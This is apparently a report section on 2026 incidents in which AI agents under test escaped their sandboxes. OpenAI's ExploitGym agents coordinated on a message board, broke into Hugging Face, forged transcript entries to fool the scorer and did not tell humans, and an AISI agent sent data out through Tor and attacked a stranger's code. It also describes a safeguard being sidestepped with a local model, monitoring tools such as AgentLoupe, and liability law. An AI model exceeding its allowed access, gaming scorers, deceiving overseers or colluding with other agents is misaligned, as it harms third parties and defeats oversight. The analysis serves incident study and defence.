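On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days before the alert, on 25 July.

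The alarm came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, and there was no monitoring of the evaluation itself. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If it hadn't, its traffic would have been an ordinary connection to a popular website that AISI allowed it to visit, and the run might have continued until it ended by itself or somebody read the transcript.

People outside AISI had already dealt with the worst of the attack. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malware opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, and the person then posted the warning. The agent replied, so it was still running, and this person almost certainly knew about the attack before AISI did. AISI says it has found no resulting real-world harm, but that in several cases harm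 was narrowly avoided and this depended on people being vigilant.

Stopping the runs did not retrieve the emails or remove the fake accounts. AISI had to ask GitHub to help clean up what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident was much larger and began in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox and could install software from an internal server. The agents discovered they could leave each other messages on this server, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

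The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of those took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not take part. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

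The length of the incident depends on which event is counted as its start. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first reached the outside internet on 8 July, obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and made their last significant intrusion there on 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the campaign at roughly four and a half days, which fits a start on 9 July, when the agents first broke into a system outside OpenAI.

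Like the agent at PocketOS, these agents used credentials that people had left exposed. One found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The agents eventually obtained production passwords, private code and limited internal data by using these logins and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's software.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to know how OpenAI scored them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed, with no reason to attack Hugging Face.

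None of the agents told a human, either. Wijk and colleagues searched their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to do it. Giving agents an obvious place to report might help, though some of these agents treated the message board as the authority to report to.

### Six warnings

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring, according to the news article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data had been affected.

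By then OpenAI had received several signs that its agents were out of bounds.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and disallowed internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | An alert showed scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop |
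| 5 July | The software server had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
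| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

Detection was only part of OpenAI's problem. In June its tools raised an alert and its staff correctly identified the source, but they treated the activity as something they might expect from a hacking test. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. The rebuild closed the route the agents had been using, but the agents found another within a day of the tests resuming.

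The alert on 19 July came just over eight days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's confidential data, and it concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped after attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken even longer to connect them to that attack.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of the underlying machines. At 17:34, an agent solved the task OpenAI had set it.

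### Rebuilding the story

Hugging Face reconstructed a timeline from about 17,600 logged events. Its security team first tried to analyse them with Claude models, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. An operator who expects to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand whether the model's safeguards will block the material.

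Wijk and colleagues worked from inside OpenAI, where they had the agents' transcripts, including private reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions and had gaps, partly because some of the agents' machines had reset. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained false entries. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while another ran, and were trying to fool the scorer. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

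Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's private code was malicious. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The broad outline is well supported because the transcripts and the board can be checked against each other, but the details about motive are less certain.

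### What each record misses

Both investigations had to combine records because no single record was complete. Suppose a user asks an agent at 4 p.m. to free up space in a cloud storage account. The agent writes a script, schedules it for 3 a.m. and ends its run. The script then deletes a folder of family photos along with the old downloads.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
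| The agent's summary | "I've scheduled a clean-up for tonight" | Anything the agent got wrong or left out, and everything that happened later |
| The transcript | The request, the script and the command that scheduled it | The deletion, which ran without the model |
| The storage provider's log | Deletions at 3 a.m. using the owner's credential | Whether a person, an agent or a script sent them, and why |
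| Network traffic | An encrypted connection to the provider at 3 a.m. | Which files the script deleted |
| Operating-system traces | The scheduler starting the script, and the script opening a connection | The request that led the agent to write it |

The agent's own summary is the weakest of these forms of evidence, since agents in earlier cases falsely reported success. The AISI agent told its critics that nothing in its code downloaded or ran anything. A transcript is much better evidence, but only if the program that records it runs where the agent cannot reach it.

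An agent usually cannot reach a service's log, because someone else keeps it. Hugging Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's software server, but that alone could not show that a test had gone wrong. Network records alerted AISI, but they work best when the destination is unusual. If an agent sends its traffic through a permitted server, as OpenAI's did, a monitor at the sandbox shows only that server as the destination.

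Operating-system traces show what programs did, regardless of what the agent wrote, but they are also the hardest to interpret. In the example, the script's parent process is the system's scheduler, which starts dozens of harmless jobs a day, and the agent had exited eleven hours earlier.

### Tracing a delayed job back to its request

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, presented a way to close that last gap. Their tool runs small monitoring programs inside the core of Linux, so the agent's own software does not have to change. In the storage example it would work like this:

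1. The agent sends the user's request to the model. AgentLoupe reads the text before the machine encrypts it, and gives the exchange a number.
2. The agent's process carries that number. When it writes the script, AgentLoupe attaches the number to the file.
3. At 3 a.m. the scheduler opens and runs the file, and the number passes to the new process.
4. The process connects to the storage provider, and AgentLoupe records the connection under the same number.

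An investigator who starts from the connection can look up the number and find the request from the previous afternoon. Older tools that follow only the agent and the programs it starts would be unable to trace the activity past the scheduler. Tools that match events by time would not reliably identify which of the day's requests was responsible.

The researchers tried AgentLoupe on two cases. In one, an agent installed a harmful job that the scheduler ran later. The tool collected 165 log entries and linked the job's network connection to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. In the other, an agent left a harmful instruction in a file, and an agent in a separate session read and followed it. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file.

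The tool slowed Claude Code modestly, adding 4.5%, 7.7% and 8.0% to its running time on three tasks, each run five times.

The method worked in two cases, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many links it misses or how many false ones it creates, so its reliability is unknown. False links are a danger because if every file an agent touches passes on the agent's number, much of the machine's activity could eventually look like the agent's work. The tool limits this by starting a new number with each request. The researchers also explain why an earlier tool, AgentSight, would have failed in both cases, but they leave a direct comparison to future work.

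AgentLoupe would have suited the scripts that Ash left running in the always-on experiment, since their owner could have used it to trace each one to a stranger's message. It would have been less useful against OpenAI's agents. It stores its numbers on one machine, so it presumably could not trace a message through a server to an agent on another machine. Agents that take full control of a machine could also switch the tool off, unless it sends its records elsewhere as it runs.

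### Watching live or reading later

Even when complete, these records may help only after an agent has acted. After the AISI incident, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during an evaluation.

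OpenAI has extended its live monitoring from internal coding agents to training and evaluations. A monitor examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

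OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved its searches for this behaviour after it knew what had happened. OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate. The rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor, since the staff who investigated the June alert knew what the agents were doing and let them continue.

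A one-hour delay in noticing the agents would have been acceptable at Hugging Face, where more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of confidential data and the first time an agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. The most serious AISI run lasted at least 34 hours. But an hour is far too long for a single destructive request like the one at PocketOS, which has to be blocked before it runs.

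The monitor also has to be able to identify suspicious activity. In a separate exercise, AISI had agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' permissions.

Reading the agent's reasoning is now one of the most informative methods, but it may not remain so. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

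Later review is still needed because it can cover far more runs and look for things that nobody knew to watch for. Anthropic searched past transcripts after four incidents in which its prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. A first scan looked for signs of internet use, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about incidents of the same kind, but less so about any that the first scan was not designed to find.

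### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

In AISI's table, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger in one in five runs, but AISI had asked the agents to hack, removed the filters that would normally intervene and, in some runs, made the task look impossible. The rate is therefore not a forecast for unattended runs in general. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

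The OpenAI figures are even less suited to estimating a rate. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. Once a few agents had found a way into Hugging Face, over 90% of those already active on the board quickly joined the attack, so the 700 attackers' decisions were not independent.

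Ordinary safeguards appear to make a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that its customers get, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100, though not to zero. The instructions for ExploitGym had already told the agents to use only the intended flaw, but many attacked Hugging Face after acknowledging in their reasoning that doing so was out of scope.

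Agents in ordinary use are far more numerous than AISI's agents, and they also have access that AISI's lacked, such as to their owner's email account and saved passwords. If an agent overstepped this badly in one run out of 100,000, a million runs would produce ten incidents. Nobody knows the real rate, and counting the known cases would not reveal it, because most operators have no security team to notice unusual traffic and never read the transcript.

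## Who answers for what an unattended agent does

Operators may be liable for what their agents do even if they never read the transcripts. Liability depends on whether a contract nobody reviewed is binding, whether a user may send an agent into a service whose owner objects, and whether someone must be able to monitor and stop the system. As of late 2026, US law is fairly settled on the first question, an appeals court has answered part of the second, and the main European rules on the third do not yet apply.

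### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, completed the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in 1999, when online shops were still new. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that applies nationwide.

The uniform Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. An AI agent fits that definition easily. Section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature publishes as *Automated transaction*, sets out three rules:

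1. Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".
2. An electronic agent and a person can form a contract, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the shop's software will then complete the sale.
3. Other law, mainly ordinary contract law, determines the terms.

Suppose an agent orders five cloud servers at two in the morning. The provider's software checks the key, starts the servers and begins charging. Both sides are programs, so the first rule applies, and the operator can't refuse the bill on the grounds that no person was involved at the time. The operator will also have accepted the provider's terms when opening the account. AWS's terms make customers responsible for activity under their accounts whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS broke the agreement.

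Section 14 does not settle whether the order was the operator's own act. According to a document in the Alaska Legislature's records, the uniform Act is not a general contracting statute and leaves the substantive rules of contract unchanged. The E-SIGN Act protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under the uniform Act's official comments, the program is a tool and its user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and write their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

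### Was the DN42 mistake the agent's?

The DN42 operator blamed the AWS bill on the agent's repeated deployments. That may well be an accurate account of what went wrong, but it is a weak reason not to pay, at least under US law. (The operator's country is not public.)

The operator's best argument is that the agent is like an employee, and a company can sometimes refuse to pay for something an employee had no authority to buy. The operator isn't known to have approved those servers. But a company usually has to pay if it gave the seller good reason to think the employee had authority, and a key that can create any server gives AWS that reason. An AI agent also isn't a legal person, so AWS has nobody else to bill.

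The operator could instead argue that the order was a mistake. Section 10 of the uniform Act lets an individual cancel after making an error with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. This helps a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but it would probably not help the operator, because the operator's own software made the error and AWS had already supplied the servers. Under ordinary contract law, one side can rarely cancel a contract over its own mistake unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. AWS had little reason to suspect a mistake, since many customers deploy several copies of a template on purpose.

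*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned a trading program simpler than today's agents. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led the program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what the programmer knew when writing the program, because it always did the same thing in the same circumstances. A language model can act differently in the same circumstances, so a court would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at what the operator knew when starting the run or when the first warning arrived.

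In 2024, Air Canada made an argument similar to the DN42 operator's after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision doesn't bind US courts, but they would probably reach a similar result.

The operator may have owed the full DN42 charge even though AWS later reduced it. If the operator could prove a defect in the agent, blaming the agent would be a stronger argument against its developer than against AWS, though software licences commonly exclude or limit such claims.

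### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose access is it?

Unlike the DN42 operator, whose business AWS wanted, Perplexity's agent was unwelcome in Amazon's shop. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

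According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's shop. Perplexity declined to label traffic from Comet's assistant in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

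Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant there. It also complained of harm to its business, such as having to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that its servers never contacted Amazon's and that the assistant acted for customers in their own accounts. It called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

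In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's shop, relying on a 2016 appeals court decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had used Facebook members' accounts with their permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court held that the members' permission was no longer enough. It compared Facebook to a bank, which can refuse to let someone in even if a customer has lent them the key to a safe deposit box.

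On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains why. The court reasoned that Perplexity itself did not "access" Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser contacted them. The assistant could not access them for Perplexity either, because the CFAA concerns access by a person and the assistant is a tool. The court also applied the rule that judges should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

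On the court's reasoning, the customer hadn't passed access on to anyone, so the court did not decide whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's refusal. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) likewise notes that the court focused on who accessed Amazon's computers rather than whether Perplexity had authorisation.

The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service. A customer who uses one anyway might lose their account or face a claim for breach of contract. In a comment on McCarthy's (2026) blog post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. If the user is the one accessing the site, a website may pursue the user instead of the developer.

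The ruling may not protect agents that work differently from Comet. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents use. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and logs in with a stored password looks much more like Power Ventures. An agent that runs from a browser on the user's own computer is closer to Comet, but it may act while the user is asleep. Comet's assistant acted on a customer's request, and a court might see a weaker link to the user if a scheduled job decides what to buy. Still, it would be surprising if a court that calls the assistant a tool stopped doing so because the user was absent.

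The decision is also not final. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success on the evidence so far. The case has returned to the district court, and the appeals court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

### Must someone be able to stop the agent?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. An agent that rents servers or tidies an inbox would not normally count as high-risk. The Act's duties for deployers, its term for users of AI systems, also exclude personal, non-professional use.

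Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

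These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so no court has had to decide whether an unattended run complies with them.

In one hypothetical case, a company's agent reads 400 job applications overnight and emails rejections to 300 people. Selecting job applicants is one of the listed uses. Nobody watches the agent, but it keeps a log, sends alerts and has a stop control.

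| What the overseer must be able to do | How logs, alerts and a stop control help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice unexpected behaviour | An alert can report an unusual number of rejections | The overseer is asleep, or the agent rejects the usual number of people for bad reasons |
| Avoid relying on the system too much | The log lets the overseer check a sample of decisions | The overseer approves the sample without reading it |
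| Override or reverse a decision | The overseer can correct the ranking in the morning | The rejection emails have already gone out |
| Stop the system safely | A control outside the model can end the run | A background script keeps sending emails |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to see every step. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and how the deployer uses it. The article generally requires two people to verify each result, but only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Legislators could have written a similar rule for all high-risk systems if they had wanted someone to approve every action.

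Article 14 requires oversight to be effective while the system is in use, and reading a log the next morning can't stop an email sent overnight. The evidence on inattentive approval also suggests that requiring someone to approve each rejection would achieve little. The company would have a much stronger case if the agent only ranked applications overnight and a trained recruiter reviewed them before any rejection went out. The company could instead have someone on call with the authority to stop the run, but alerts would have to arrive early enough for that person to act.

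Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a business that makes a general AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can become its provider. A company that sets up a general-purpose agent to screen applicants might therefore have to meet Article 14's design requirements itself. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects on people, so the company can't ignore the issue until 2027.

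### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers organisations that deploy agents for any purpose, so it would apply to a coding agent like the one at PocketOS. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

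The framework's advice fits unattended runs more closely than the EU's text does. It recommends that organisations limit an agent to the tools and data it needs, and require human approval at checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making a payment. Automated monitoring should cover the work between checkpoints. The framework also warns that people may trust an agent too much, and recommends checking whether human oversight works.

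An organisation can satisfy this advice without watching every step, but not by giving an agent access to everything and reading the log later. The main weakness of the advice is that nobody has to follow it. Once the EU's oversight rules apply, companies can be fined for breaking them, but the rules will not cover most of the agents in this report. Singapore's framework covers far more of them but carries no penalty of its own, though a court might use it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

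### California v. OpenAI: could anyone have foreseen it?

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed safeguards that its public models have, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

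California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits, and court orders to end the alleged danger. The penalties would apply to each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, according to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

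OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab faces. This could help OpenAI if its precautions were normal for the industry, but if agents escape from tests at every lab, the danger is also easier to foresee. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by advocacy groups four days earlier, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants over similar events.

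Courts usually ask whether a careful person would have expected the general kind of harm that occurred. OpenAI could argue that nobody would have predicted agents organising through a software server and then attacking another company to learn how their test was scored, but the state has a strong case on the broader question. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack and had tried to isolate them, and its staff had traced an alert in June to the same tests. The isolation also helps OpenAI because it shows that the company took precautions, so the dispute may come down to whether those precautions were good enough.

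A judgment might not settle the matter, because the state could win its claim that OpenAI misled the public without proving that the attack was foreseeable. That claim depends on what OpenAI promised and what it did. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not implement the continuous monitoring described in its own safety policy. A company that had promised less might be harder to sue on this ground, which would give companies an incentive to promise less.

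California Attorney General Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). California has already put much of this view into law. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

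A win for California would not make every operator liable, since few run hundreds of agents with hacking safeguards removed. But each published incident makes similar ones easier to foresee. After the PocketOS incident, an operator who leaves a powerful key where an agent can read it will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Operator, developer and service

More than one party may be responsible. Suppose the car rental firms wanted compensation for the Saturday they spent without bookings after an agent deleted PocketOS's database. The table sets out hypothetical arguments that each company might face, from the rental firms or from another company in the chain. No one is known to have brought these claims.

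| Company | What it controlled | Argument against it | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the operator | The agent's access and its own backups | It left a powerful token in a file and had no recent outside backup | Its contract may limit what it owes customers |
| Railway, the service | The token's permissions and the speed of deletion | It offered no narrow token for managing domains and deleted the data at once | The token was valid and the documentation carried a warning |
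| Cursor, the agent program's developer | Checks on the agent's commands | Its advertised guardrails did not stop the deletion | PocketOS may have chosen settings that allowed it |
| Anthropic, the model's developer | The model's training | The model guessed instead of checking | It did not choose the agent's tools or access |

The rental firms would probably seek compensation from PocketOS first, because they had a contract with it. PocketOS could then try to recover some of the money from the other companies, but their terms may leave PocketOS with most of the loss. Arguably the operator should pay, since it chooses the task and the access and can decide not to run the agent. But an operator can't add a missing permission to someone else's service. Railway could delay deletions for all its customers at once, and did so within a week. It would have less reason to make that change if it didn't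 risk having to pay for such accidents.

The EU is about to shift some of this cost to developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive also covers destroyed data, unless the owner used the data for professional purposes. If a defective agent deleted a family's photos, the family could therefore have a claim against the agent's developer, but a company like PocketOS could not use the directive to recover the cost of losing its database.
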